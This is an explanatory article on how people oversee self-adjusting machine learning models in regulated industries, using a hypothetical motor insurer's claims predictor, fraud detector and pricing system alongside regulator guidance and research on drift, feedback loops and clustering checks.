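# Human oversight of self-adjusting machine learning models in regulated industries

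## What is a self-adjusting model, and who oversees it?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer derives a rule from data instead of following one written by a programmer. Insurers use it to price policies and look for fraud, banks use it to assess borrowers, and hospitals use it to read scans. Some models stay fixed once they are in use, while others adjust to newer data or learn from the results of their own decisions. A self-adjusting model is one whose parameters or structure change in use through an automatic process, whether or not a person approves each change. Human oversight covers the arrangements by which people direct, check and correct such a model, and switch it off if necessary.

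A hypothetical motor insurer uses three models. Its claims predictor estimates what each policy will cost in claims over the next year, and adjusts every month as new claims settle. Its fraud detector groups similar incoming claims and flags those that fit no group. Its renewal pricing system sets the price for customers whose policies are about to run out, records whether they renew, and adjusts later prices accordingly.

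### From a fixed formula to a moving one

A model is a mathematical function that takes facts about a case and returns a number or a category. A very simple version of the claims predictor might start from a base cost of €400 a year and multiply it by a factor for each thing the insurer knows about the driver. If the factor for drivers under 25 is 1.6, a young driver has an expected cost of €640. The 400 and the 1.6 are parameters. During training, an algorithm sets them by searching for the values that bring the predictions closest to what past policies cost. A hyperparameter is a setting that governs how a model learns, such as the number of groups in the fraud detector, or the learning rate, which determines how far new data can move the parameters at each step.

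According to *Machine learning in risk models* (2021), a consultation paper by Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, and the country's central bank, the modeller chooses the type of model and its hyperparameters. These choices determine the set of functions the model could become, and training then selects one of them. Complex models often have no single best candidate, and the selection can depend partly on chance, so repeated training may produce different results even when the team keeps everything it controls the same.

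A locked model gives the same output for the same input until people release a new version. The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, uses nearly the same definition in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* (2024). A model of any complexity can be locked, including a large neural network (a model built from layers of connected calculations, often with millions of parameters).

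Recalibration adjusts the parameters to newer data but keeps the inputs and the form. After a month of new claims, the factor for young drivers might fall from 1.6 to 1.5, lowering a 22-year-old's expected cost to €600 even though the driver's circumstances haven't changed. Retraining goes further. It fits the model again on updated data and may also change its structure, for example by replacing the single factor for young drivers with several that depend on the car. Either can run on a schedule. Online learning goes furthest, updating the model continuously while it is in use, case by case or in small batches, so a customer who asks for a price at nine and again at noon may get quotes from two different versions of the model.

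Oversight depends on the pause between working out a change and putting it into effect. The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper, splits adaptation into two stages. In the learning stage, the algorithm derives a change from new data, and in the updating stage, the new version goes into use. A monthly recalibration that requires an actuary's signature leaves days between the two stages, while online learning leaves hardly any time for review. The recalibrated model behaves like a locked one between signatures, but it still counts as self-adjusting because an automatic process produces each change.

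### Three ways of learning

Supervised learning trains a model on past cases, each paired with the right answer, called a label. The claims predictor learns this way, since the insurer knows what its old policies cost.

Unsupervised learning looks for patterns in unlabeled data. A fraud detector trained this way receives claims that aren't marked as honest or fraudulent, so it can only flag those that look different from the rest.

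Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The system acts, receives a reward (the number its builders want it to maximise), and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. The renewal pricing system tries different prices on real customers, and its reward might be the profit from those who renew.

German supervisors hold all three types to the same standard. BaFin expects firms to judge each use on its own characteristics, and it reported in 2021 that supervised learning was more common in practice than the other types.

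### Where people can take control

People can exercise control at eight points in the life of a model. The examples are the motor insurer's.

| Control point | What people decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the model is for, and what is off limits | The claims predictor estimates costs; nobody may use it to settle a claim |
| Data | Which records and variables the model can learn from | Analysts leave out claims that are still open |
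| Form of the model | Its type, inputs and hyperparameters | Analysts set the fraud detector to form twelve groups |
| Objective | What counts as doing well | The pricing reward counts profit over three years, not one |
| Update trigger | What starts an update: a date, an amount of new data, an alarm | The claims predictor recalibrates at each month's end |
| Release | Whether an update goes live, and on whose authority | An actuary compares old and new predictions, then signs |
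| Use of the output | What follows from a result, and who can overrule it | A fraud flag sends a claim to an investigator and never refuses it |
| Shutdown | When the system stops, and what takes over | If renewal prices jump, staff go back to a fixed price table |

With a locked model, a single human decision both triggers and releases an update, because someone decides that the old version should no longer be used and replaces it. Automation separates these two steps. A schedule can start the update, and the new version is then released automatically unless the insurer has kept a human review or a set of tests before release. According to BaFin, a firm should have a thorough justification before it lets a model adapt at high frequency.

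People choose the form of the model once, before launch, and that choice limits how far all later automatic changes can go. A formula with ten factors can recalibrate every night for years and will still be a formula with ten factors. A neural network can change far more, and retraining can alter even its number of layers.

### Approving, watching and setting limits

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) name three forms of human involvement, and datacraft's *Human oversight* gives short definitions based on them. Human-in-the-loop means a person intervenes in every decision. Human-on-the-loop means people intervene while designing the system and then monitor it as it runs. Human-in-command means people oversee the system as a whole and decide when and how to use it.

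At the motor insurer, an investigator who must approve every refusal of a suspicious claim is in the loop. A pricing manager who watches the day's renewal offers on a screen, and can block them, is on the loop. The senior managers who capped the pricing system's premium increases at 10% are in command, although they may never see an offer. A firm can use all three at once, and the labels matter less than what each person could stop and whether they would know in time.

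These definitions concern a model's decisions, but the same choice applies to a self-adjusting model's updates. The insurer could have an investigator approve every fraud decision while the detector redraws its groups each week without review. The investigator would then be judging claims whose selection no one had checked. Alternatively, an actuary could approve every recalibration of the claims predictor while no one reviews individual prices. For a model that makes thousands of small decisions, the second arrangement probably gives more control, since changing one factor changes the expected cost of every young driver at once.

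### Who does the overseeing

Oversight starts with the developers, the data scientists and actuaries who build a model. They make most of the early choices in the table and know the model's weak spots better than anyone, but they are also the least able to judge it objectively. The *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) therefore recommends that the people who provide oversight be independent of model development. The IAIS brings together supervisors from more than 200 jurisdictions, and its application papers give advice but add no new requirements. Insurers call the independent overseers the second line. Their main task is validation, which means checking that a model does its intended job and identifying its limits.

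Senior management is responsible for the model day to day. Two of the duties the IAIS lists apply directly to self-adjusting systems. Managers should arrange suitable record keeping where the basis of future decisions could change autonomously. Where a system uses reinforcement learning, they should also be open about its objectives and how it balances short-term against long-term rewards. The board oversees senior management and has to challenge its decisions, which requires some understanding of what the models can and cannot do. An insurer that relies heavily on AI in matters that affect its customers needs AI expertise on its board.

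The outside supervisor's staff examine whether the insurer's own arrangements work, and they can ask for the records. They do not run the model or sign off on its updates. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, addressed its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) to national supervisors. The opinion clarifies how existing insurance law applies to AI systems.

As a model changes, it can become unclear which of these groups is responsible for it. In an example from the IAIS, a data scientist is responsible for the initial deployment, but responsibility may pass to the business side as the system adapts to new policyholder information. The head of pricing at the motor insurer could then be responsible for a system that her team did not build and that has changed since the handover. The IAIS suggests a written matrix of who is responsible at each stage, with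 a structured handover. An insurer that buys its model from a supplier is still responsible for it, often with little access to the code or the training data, and the IAIS advises writing the process for updates and retraining into the contract. It also suggests considering kill switches, which stop a system under conditions specified in advance.

### Why regulators prefer a fixed object

A validator needs a model that doesn't change during testing. Test results are evidence about the version tested, so if checking the claims predictor takes six weeks and the model recalibrates every month, the finished report describes a version no longer in use. BaFin raises this problem, asking which version a firm should validate when it retrains a model frequently. Similarly, a customer who disputes a price from March is entitled to an answer about the model as it stood then, so someone must have kept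 that version.

Approval depends even more on the model staying fixed, though approval is rarer than people tend to assume. BaFin does not generally approve algorithms. The relevant exception is the internal models banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. Banks must report changes to these models, and some changes require permission first. Frequent adaptation makes it harder to distinguish routine maintenance from a model change that the supervisor has to assess.

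The preference for locked models is strongest in medical devices. In 2019 the FDA conceded that traditional device regulation "was not designed for adaptive AI/ML technologies", and the machine learning software it had allowed onto the market by then was typically locked. The FDA has since created a route for changes agreed in advance. Even so, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that AI devices on the market are still generally locked after authorisation, and by June 2026 more than 1,500 had FDA clearance or authorisation.

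### The risks of freezing and of changing

Even a locked model is subject to drift, a change in the incoming data or in the relation between inputs and outcomes that makes the model less accurate. If the motor insurer starts to attract many owners of electric cars, the incoming data have changed. If the same cars with the same drivers cost more to repair because parts have become expensive, the relation has changed, and the application forms will not show it. The terminology is inconsistent. Afdideh and colleagues use "concept drift" only for the changed relation, while the IAIS uses it for a change in the distribution of the data, which the FDA calls "data drift".

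The IAIS warns that a pricing model that fails to adapt can lead an insurer to undercharge or overcharge its customers, which can affect its profits and balance sheet. The damage may also be hard to notice, because no single patient or policyholder has an accident to report. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual decline, which is not a reportable event.

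Letting the model change brings a different risk. The IAIS includes adaptability among its criteria for judging how risky an AI system is, because unintended bias may develop as the model moves away from the last approved version. Updates in or near real time call for extra care. BaFin warns that after several rounds of retraining, a model may soon weigh its inputs entirely differently from the original, and the old validation may then be void.

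Afdideh and colleagues deliberately produced both kinds of failure. They built a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hospital records, and retrained it ten times while a set of rules decided whether each new version was fit for release. The first version caught 72% of sepsis cases in a fixed test set of 4,067 patients. In one round they fed in 100 records with wildly distorted measurements. The version already in use failed on them, which shows the risk of leaving a model unchanged. The retrained version passed on the fixed test set, but that does not show that it would have handled the distorted records any better.

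The last round added 25,000 records with corrupted labels and measurements, which then made up about half of the training data. The retrained model caught only 43% of sepsis cases. A common summary score, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, fell only from 0.92 to 0.91, so anyone relying on that score alone would have released the update. The update failed the release rules, but the version in use was also failing on the corrupted batch (corrupted labels would probably make any model look bad), so neither version was fit to rely on. These were engineered tests with illustrative thresholds, and they don't show how often this happens, but they do support deciding on a fallback before the model goes live.

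## What do people control in a supervised model that recalibrates itself?

When a supervised model recalibrates itself, the algorithm updates the numbers in the formula. It doesn't change people's earlier choices about what to predict, which data to use and what kind of formula to fit. The motor insurer's claims predictor estimates the chance that a policy leads to a claim within the year (8% on average) and the average cost of a claim (€5,000), then multiplies them to get the base cost of €400.

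### Human choices and the algorithm's search

The team first defines the target by deciding whether "a claim" means every accident a customer reports or only those the insurer pays for, since the two give different rates. It then labels each past policy 1 if it led to a claim and 0 if it did not, and decides how long to wait before marking a policy as claim-free. The team also picks the model's inputs, such as the driver's age and the type of car, and the model family, the general form of its formula. Suppose it picks logistic regression, which gives each input a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. It must also choose the training window, which is how far back the data go. A one-year window lets the model pick up changes quickly, but a single icy winter can distort its predictions.

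People also choose the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to minimize. A common choice for probabilities is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If 10 policies in 100 lead to a claim and the model predicts 8% for all of them, the average loss is 0.3276. Predicting 12% gives 0.3271, and predicting 10% gives 0.3251, the lowest value a single shared prediction can reach. These differences are small but enough to lead training to 10%.

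Changing the loss function changes the result, even with the same data. If the insurer counts every claim twice because it worries more about missed claims than false alarms, the search settles at about 18%. Later recalibrations won't correct this, since they all use the same loss function. An overseer who reviews only the monthly parameters would not see that the 18% came from the loss function.

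### How much each kind of update hands over

Statisticians describe the smallest updates with one equation. It uses the logit of a probability p, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p):

logit p′ = a + b logit p

Here p is the old prediction and p′ is the new one. A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the event happens, in which case the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. According to *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models*, a negative intercept means the old model predicted too much risk, and a slope below 1 means its weights were too large. The table starts with the update that lets the algorithm change the least.

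| Update | What the algorithm sets | What stays fixed | Can two customers swap places in the risk ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept shift | a, with b held at 1 | The original formula | No |
| Intercept and slope | a and b | The original formula | No, if b is positive |
| Full refit | Every weight | The inputs and the form | Yes |
| New structure | The weights and parts of the form, such as which inputs to combine | The target, the loss function and the list of possible inputs | Yes |
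| Online updating | The weights, after each case or small batch | The target, the loss function and the learning rate | Yes, at any time |

Online updating comes last because it leaves people so little time to review changes. An online method that adjusted only the intercept would still take very little control away from people. Clinical statisticians usually reserve "recalibration" for the methods in the first two rows, though a full refit also leaves the model's inputs and form unchanged.

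Suppose the claims predictor forecasts claims on 8% of policies and the true rate is 10%. The logit of 8% is −2.442 and the logit of 10% is −2.197, so the intercept must rise by about 0.245. This is exact if every policy has the same prediction and close if the predictions vary. The shift multiplies every driver's predicted odds of a claim by 1.28, so a predicted probability of 4% rises to 5.1%, and one of 20% rises to 24.2%.

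If the algorithm can also change the slope, it might set b to 0.8 and a to −0.243. A driver at 8% moves to 10%, as before, but a driver at 4% now moves to 5.8% and one at 20% moves only to 20.5%. An actuary who checks only the typical driver can't tell the two updates apart, although the second puts far more of the increase on careful drivers. After a full refit, the actuary also has to check individual groups, because a change to one weight can raise some customers' predictions without changing others.

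### More freedom needs more data

Updates with more free parameters can correct more kinds of error, but they also pick up more noise. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) measured this trade-off in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*. They built a score from a 2015 survey of American high-school students, froze it, and applied it to the surveys of 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023. For each later survey, they compared the frozen score with an intercept shift, an intercept-and-slope update and a full refit, using 250 to 4,000 new labels. Across the five surveys, 68,682 students answered the question about suicide attempts.

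With 250 labels, refitting was worse than leaving the score alone. It lowered the AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it) by about 0.04 in every survey. The intercept shift beat the refit in all 50 repetitions, probably because 250 records contained only 19 to 27 reported attempts, too few to set all the weights. The motor insurer would have the same problem with 250 policies, which produce about 20 claims. It has far more policies in total, but perhaps not for a new electric car or a region it has just entered.

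The intercept shift brought the score within the researchers' calibration limits in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 labels, depending on the survey, and in 92% to 100% with 2,000 labels. In 2021, the frozen score was already well calibrated, and updating it on small samples mostly added noise. These figures come from one score and one series of surveys, so an insurer may need a different number of labels.

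Larger updates can improve predictions when the data support them. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* reports Brier scores, the average squared gap between predictions and outcomes, for a model of early pregnancy outcomes. The original model scored 0.172 on later patients. Adjusting the intercept lowered the score to 0.165, adjusting the slope as well lowered it to 0.158, and a full refit lowered it to 0.157. Adding a new predictor and letting the model's form change lowered it to 0.150. A formal test favoured refitting over the simpler methods, but almost two-thirds of the total improvement came from adjusting only the intercept and slope.

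The timing of updates also matters. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats it as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of mistakes. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, ran 3,933 simulations on artificial data, network-intrusion records and loan defaults, with three rules for when to retrain: a fixed schedule, an error threshold and a statistical drift detector. For models that stayed frozen between retrainings, the choice of rule changed accuracy by 15 to 55 percentage points after the data shifted. The fixed schedule did best after sudden and gradual shifts, and the other two did better only when conditions switched back and forth. The error threshold often wasted its limited retrainings on noise before the shift.

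In Dasari's 54 comparisons, none of the retraining rules made a practically significant difference to a model that was already updating after every case. This is the best evidence here for continuous learning, but Dasari used a simple linear model and assumed that the right answer arrived immediately after each prediction, whereas a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults.

Dasari also checked a card-fraud dataset in which 190 of 428 inputs had shifted significantly, but the model's performance did not consistently get worse. An alarm based on the inputs alone would have prompted an update that the model may not have needed.

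### Claims that arrive late

Insurers don't get their labels immediately either. De Virgilis, Lupton and colleagues (2022) note in *Machine Learning in Insurance* that machine learning methods for estimating claims can retrain themselves automatically, but that accurate loss estimates may take months or years to become available. This delay can make automatic recalibration ineffective.

Suppose the true claim rate has risen to 10%, but customers have not yet reported a fifth of the claims. The insurer's records show a rate of 8%, which is what the model predicts. The algorithm therefore sets the intercept change at zero, and the monthly report shows a perfectly calibrated model. At €5,000 a claim, the insurer is underestimating costs by €100 a policy, or €10 million on 100,000 policies. If the model had started with the correct figure of 10%, recalibration would have lowered the intercept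 by 0.245 and made the model wrong.

Actuaries can train the model only on policies old enough for nearly all their claims to have come in, but such data can be years out of date. They can also correct for the missing claims. If they know that customers have reported 80% of claims, they divide the recorded rate of 8% by 0.8 and get 10%. But this correction depends on customers reporting at the same speed as before. If a new phone app raises the reported share to 90%, the recorded rate becomes 9%, and dividing by 0.8 gives 11.25% instead of 10%.

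The second estimate, the average cost of a claim, has a similar problem. Claims for serious injuries usually take longer to settle than claims for dented doors, so the newly settled claims a model learns from include too many cheap ones. People have to decide when a label is ready to use, and an automatic schedule cannot check whether they decided well.

### Customers who leave no outcome

The insurer never gets labels for some applicants. If it declines someone, it can't find out whether that person would have had an accident, and the same is true of someone who gets a high quote and buys elsewhere. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, meaning that the insurer's earlier decisions determine whose outcomes it can observe.

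Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining on accepted applicants alone can produce a model as far from the right one as the permitted range of parameters allows. Their proof uses a simple case that can be pictured as lending. There are two types of applicant, and everyone would repay. The model's single parameter can favour only the rarer type, which makes up 10% of applicants. If the lender saw every applicant's outcome, retraining would set the parameter to zero and treat both types alike. But the lender sees repayments only from the type it accepts, and these are all consistent with favouring that type, so retraining pushes the parameter to its upper limit. No applicant changes behaviour, so the error comes entirely from the missing outcomes.

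They also simulated a lender that saw 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds and retrained its model after every round. Retraining only on accepted applicants ended further from the full-information result than their own method did, which makes nearly the most pessimistic plausible assumption about rejected applicants. Reusing data from earlier versions of the model hardly helped. A weakness of their method is that it needs an estimate of how quickly risk can change between similar applicants, which can't be calculated from the accepted ones. In one test, the researchers got this estimate from a small group accepted at random. Doing this in practice requires someone to agree to take on customers the model would refuse.

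### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can also change the outcome it describes, an effect known as performative prediction. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) explains that online recommendations can be self-fulfilling, because people click on what a site ranks highly, and that traffic forecasts can be self-defeating, because drivers crowd onto the recommended route.

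In insurance, the effect can work through the price. Suppose the claims predictor raises its estimate for young drivers, their premiums rise with it, and the most careful ones find a cheaper insurer. Those who stay cost more on average. Suppose their average cost is €320 plus half the premium, and the insurer sets the premium at exactly the cost the model predicts. If the premium starts at €400, the average cost comes out at €520. The insurer retrains the model and charges €520, and the cost rises to €580. With further retraining it rises to €610 and eventually settles at €640. The prediction is then right every year, but half of the cost it predicts comes from the insurer's own pricing.

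Researchers call such a resting point performatively stable, meaning that the model is the best one for the data it helps to create. Valdrighi and colleagues restate the standard condition for reaching one. If εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining brings any two starting models closer together by at least that factor, and the process converges. Here ε is how far the data can move when the parameters move, β is how sharply the loss function's gradient responds to changes in the data, and γ is how strongly the loss function curves. They add that a stable model can be far from the best available one.

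If the feedback is stronger, the model may never settle. When each extra euro of price adds €1.10 to the average cost, the same insurer's price rises from €400 to €760 and then to €1,156. Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can make the model settle, however strong the feedback. In the simplest version of his setting, the penalized predictions keep the right proportions between customers but not the right level. For the motor insurer, a penalty that halves each new estimate would hold the price at €356, while the average cost would be about €711. People set that penalty as a hyperparameter. An overseer who checked only that the predictions had stopped changing would approve a price that covers half the cost of claims.

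Existing customers can make the problem harder to spot. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) describes a worst case in which the people in the sample appear to confirm the predictions while the wider population contradicts them. It also proves that there is a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it.

### Experiments with altered data

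Most of the experimental evidence comes from hospitals. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used 31,269 intensive care records from between 1996 and 2019 to train models that predict death. They then simulated a feedback loop in which a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctor believes it and gives palliative care, and the patient dies. The next version of the model learns from the death as if the prediction had been right. To simulate this, they changed a survivor's label to death whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the doctor trusted it.

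Without this feedback, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on 1996–97 data and never updated, but with the feedback and full trust, the old model did better. Of the update methods, taking one small step on the latest batch of data, the closest to online learning, raised the false alarm rate most. Refitting on the past year alone was also among the worst methods, even though earlier research had recommended it for adapting to a new hospital record system. Updates that kept the original training data were the safest, probably because the clean labels diluted the false ones.

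Tracking the AUC would not have revealed the problem. In one test, the false alarm rate kept climbing through 50 updates, but the AUC stayed steady because the model still ranked patients in much the same order. Doctors who sometimes relied on their own judgement slowed the damage considerably. Leaving every new case that the model had flagged out of the updates worked almost as well as removing only the false labels, but it also discards many of the high-risk cases the model is meant to find. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and its assumption that every doctor fully trusts the model is indeed extreme.

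A later simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues, using data on 130,000 critical care admissions, also found that retraining could make a model worse. After retraining, a mortality model's specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) fell by 9 to 39 percent, according to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023).

Successful interventions can also make a recalibrated model less accurate. Suppose the motor insurer gives a driving coach to everyone with a predicted claim risk of 20%, and the coaching cuts their actual rate to 12%. The next recalibration lowers the predicted risk for such drivers to 12%, so they no longer qualify for a coach and their actual rate goes back up to 20%. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes the general mechanism, in which replacing a score that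 already drives interventions with an updated one leads to miscalibration. It lists credit risk assessment as one area where such prediction models are used.

Colacci and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect in practice in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. They studied CHARTwatch, a model that has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. They followed 100 consecutive alerts through staff surveys and medical records to estimate how often an alert prevented harm, then simulated retraining with a range of such rates. The simulation closest to CHARTwatch assumed that alerts prevented about 10% of the bad outcomes. Each retraining reduced AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over time. This decline is much milder than in the earlier simulations, and more believable for a model whose users often disagree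 with it, as staff did for 34 of the 100 alerts. Even so, every update could pass its own check while the model slowly got worse.

### When outcomes stop being a reliable yardstick

Overseers can check a supervised model against labels. They can wait for the claims to come in, compare them with the predictions, and test the old and new versions on the same policies. They need to check how well the model ranks cases separately from whether its predicted rates are accurate. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the AUC of the frozen score stayed between 0.852 and 0.860 for eight years, yet in 2017 the actual rate of attempts was about 18% lower than the score predicted.

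An overall match can also hide differences between groups. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tracked models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery across 1.7 million cases at US veterans' hospitals. A drift detector triggered updates when calibration got worse, between two and six times per model in ten years. The updates corrected the overall calibration. For readmission, they also returned the accuracy gap between men and women almost to its starting level. For pneumonia, they improved calibration more for men than for women, leaving a wider gap in later years than the original model had. Men made up about 91% of the cases, so they dominated any correction based on the whole population. Similarly, a motor insurer that recalibrates on all its customers will mostly correct the model for its largest groups.

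The comparison becomes much less useful once people act on the predictions. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* examines how interventions prompted by alerts make it harder to detect a model's decline. If an alert leads to treatment and the treatment works, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record. Similarly, if the motor insurer had measured its coaching scheme by prediction error, it would have counted every accident the coaches prevented as a mistake. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can also stay accurate after it goes into use and still harm people, and that a fall in its ability to rank them can be a sign that it is helping.

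## What can people check when a model learns without labels?

Unlike the claims predictor, the motor insurer's fraud detector learns without labels. People still make most of the choices that shape it, but they have much less to check its results against.

### Choosing what counts as unusual

The detector forms its twelve groups by clustering. A common clustering algorithm, k-means, starts with twelve provisional centres, assigns each claim to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its claims, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The detector then looks for anomalies, which are claims far from every centre.

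People choose the distance measure that determines which cases count as near each other. For example, a €2,000 claim for a two-year-old car could be compared with a €2,500 claim for a car of the same age and a €2,000 claim for a 14-year-old car. If the analyst records amounts in euros and ages in years, the differences are 500 and 12, so the claim for the older car looks more similar. If the analyst records amounts in thousands of euros, the differences are 0.5 and 12, so the €2,500 claim looks more similar. Analysts often divide each input by its typical spread to avoid this, but in doing so they decide that a car's age matters as much as the amount claimed.

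| Decision | What people set | What the algorithm works out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The facts about each claim that count | Which combinations are common |
| Distance | How much each input counts | Which claims are alike |
| Number of groups | Twelve | Where the twelve centres lie |
| Alarm threshold | The most unusual 1% | Which claims make up that 1% |
| Names | "Windscreen damage", "possible staged collision" | Nothing, since it only numbers the groups |

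The inputs can reflect a theory of how people cheat. *Detecting Insurance Fraud with Isolation Forests* (Debener, Heinke and Kriebel, 2021) covers 10,174 German motor claims, 52 of which investigators had identified as fraud. An isolation forest picks an input at random, splits the claims at a random value, and repeats until each claim stands alone. Unusual claims need fewer splits. To catch people who inflate a real loss, the researchers built one forest from the amount, the car and the damage. To catch people who stage an accident, they built another from its circumstances, such as the time, the country and whether the police came.

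The choice of method also affects which records are flagged. *Exploring a Hybrid Deep Learning Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025) compared an isolation forest with an autoencoder on 71,196 billing declarations in mental healthcare. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each record and tries to rebuild it, so a poor copy signals an unusual record. Each method flagged 1,140 declarations, but they agreed on only 184. Chance alone would have produced about 18 matches, so the methods do pick up something in common. Still, more than four in five of each method's flags would not have appeared if the analyst had chosen the other method.

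After the model groups the data, people name the groups by reading examples, with no correct answers to check against. *Pattern Intelligence* (2026), which uses a language model to interpret groups of health claims, states that there is "no gold-standard partition". Its final groups are 100% uniform in contract and visit type, but only because the method splits them by those two attributes. Before that split, uniformity was 66.3% in the larger of its two datasets. Between 22.9% and 45.4% of claims fitted no group, including many of the expensive, one-off denials that a reviewer would most want explained.

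### Five hundred alerts, whatever happens

If the insurer receives 50,000 claims a month and flags the most unusual 1%, it gets 500 alerts every month. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) gives the general rule that, with n cases and an assumed share ε of outliers, the detector flags the εn cases with the highest scores, where εn is rounded up. At an insurer, ε is often just a guess or is set by how many claims the investigators can handle.

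If 400 claims a month are fraudulent and the detector ranks half of them in the top 1%, investigators receive 500 alerts, of which 200 are frauds and 300 are false alarms. If the detector keeps catching half of all fraud, they receive 100 frauds and 400 false alarms when fraud halves, and 400 frauds and 100 false alarms when it doubles. A manager who watches only the number of alerts sees 500 each time. Once fraud reaches 1,000 claims a month, even a perfect ranking would miss half of it.

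If the threshold is a fixed score, the number of alerts can change, but a hailstorm could change it as easily as a fraud ring, and refitting the model can change what a given score means. The insurer could keep the 500 alerts to manage the workload and also run an unchanged copy of the detector, counting how many claims pass its old cut-off. A sudden rise in that count would at least be a reason to investigate.

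### When fraud starts to look normal

A fraud pattern can stop triggering alerts as it spreads. Suppose a ring files near-identical claims for staged collisions. At first it files 50 a month, or 0.1% of all claims, and each lies 10 units from the nearest centre. K-means is designed to minimise the sum of squared distances, and these claims add 50 × 100 = 5,000 to it. Giving them their own centre would mean merging two ordinary groups, which would add, say, 20,000. The algorithm therefore leaves the centres where they are, and the detector flags the staged collisions.

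When the staged collisions grow to 3% of claims, or 1,500 a month, they add 150,000 to the sum. That is far more than the 200 claims above which moving a centre to them reduces the sum. After the refit, the staged collisions lie almost exactly on their own centre and score as ordinary, so the 500 alerts go to other claims.

Isolation forests have a similar weakness because they rely on anomalies being "few and different", as Debener and colleagues explain, and 1,500 similar claims are no longer few. According to *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, several families of neural network detectors need training data free of anomalies. Debener and colleagues removed all identified fraud from their training data, but an insurer can only remove the fraud it has found, so any fraud it missed last month goes into the next refit as an example of a normal claim.

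People can still check the groups that clustering produces. The staged collisions now form a new group of 1,500 claims, and an analyst who reads a sample from every new or fast-growing group would probably notice how alike these claims are. If the insurer reviews only the claims that fit no group, nobody will read the staged ones.

### Groups that move after a refit

K-means numbers its groups arbitrarily. The insurer might send every claim in group 7 to an investigator because that group contains the possible staged collisions. After a refit, those claims could be in group 3 and windscreen repairs in group 7, so the investigator would receive the wrong claims. Groups can also gain or lose claims because of new data or because the algorithm started from different provisional centres.

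To measure such changes, overseers can run the old and new versions on the same claims and compare the groupings. The usual measure is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which counts pairs of claims. Warrens and van der Hoef (2022), in *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices*, write it as:

ARI = 2(NT − PQ) / (N(P + Q) − 2PQ)

N is the number of possible pairs. P is the number of pairs that share a group in the old version, Q is the number that share one in the new version, and T is the number that share one in both. The index is 1 when the groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only as much as chance would produce. It is also 1 when groups only exchange numbers, as *Comparing high dimensional partitions, with the Coclustering Adjusted Rand Index* (2017) notes, so it would not detect the swap between groups 3 and 7.

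The ARI can also suggest that a model is stable when it has lost a small group. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 claims into three groups: 600 windscreen repairs, 380 parking dents and 20 possible staged collisions, the one group the investigators cared about. After a refit, the model puts the 20 possible staged collisions in with the parking dents and moves 20 windscreen repairs into a new third group. N is 499,500, P is 251,900, Q is 247,900 and T is 240,300, which gives an ARI of 0.92.

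Warrens and van der Hoef show that this happens because a group's weight in the index grows roughly with the square of its size. The index therefore mainly reflects the large groups. The staged collisions were 2% of the claims but accounted for less than 0.1% of the pairs in the old grouping (190 of 251,900).

Checking each group separately would catch the loss. The Jaccard similarity of two groups is the number of claims in both divided by the number in either. The closest match for the 20 staged collisions is now a group of 400 that contains them all, so the similarity is 20/400, or 0.05. The two large groups score above 0.9. R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling* describes a tool that repeats this comparison on many altered samples of the data and averages the results for each group. A guide to the same tool, R Documentation's *clusterboot*, suggests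 that a stable group should average at least 0.75 and that a group averaging below 0.6 should not be trusted.

These checks can also help people choose the number of groups, which Mucha's *Assessment of Stability in Partitional Clustering Using Resampling Techniques* links closely to stability. If the twelve groups keep breaking up when the data change slightly, twelve may be the wrong number. But a stable grouping isn't necessarily useful. A fraud detector that never changed would get a perfect stability score even if fraudsters changed their methods.

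### Why investigators' findings are a biased check

An insurer can test a fraud detector by checking whether investigators confirm its alerts, but investigators look at few claims. In the German data, staff referred between 0.9% and 3.2% of claims to the special investigation unit, depending on the type of damage. A fraudulent claim that nobody investigates stays in the records as honest, so if a new detector flags it in a later test, the insurer will count the alert as a mistake. The same problem of selective labels affects the claims predictor.

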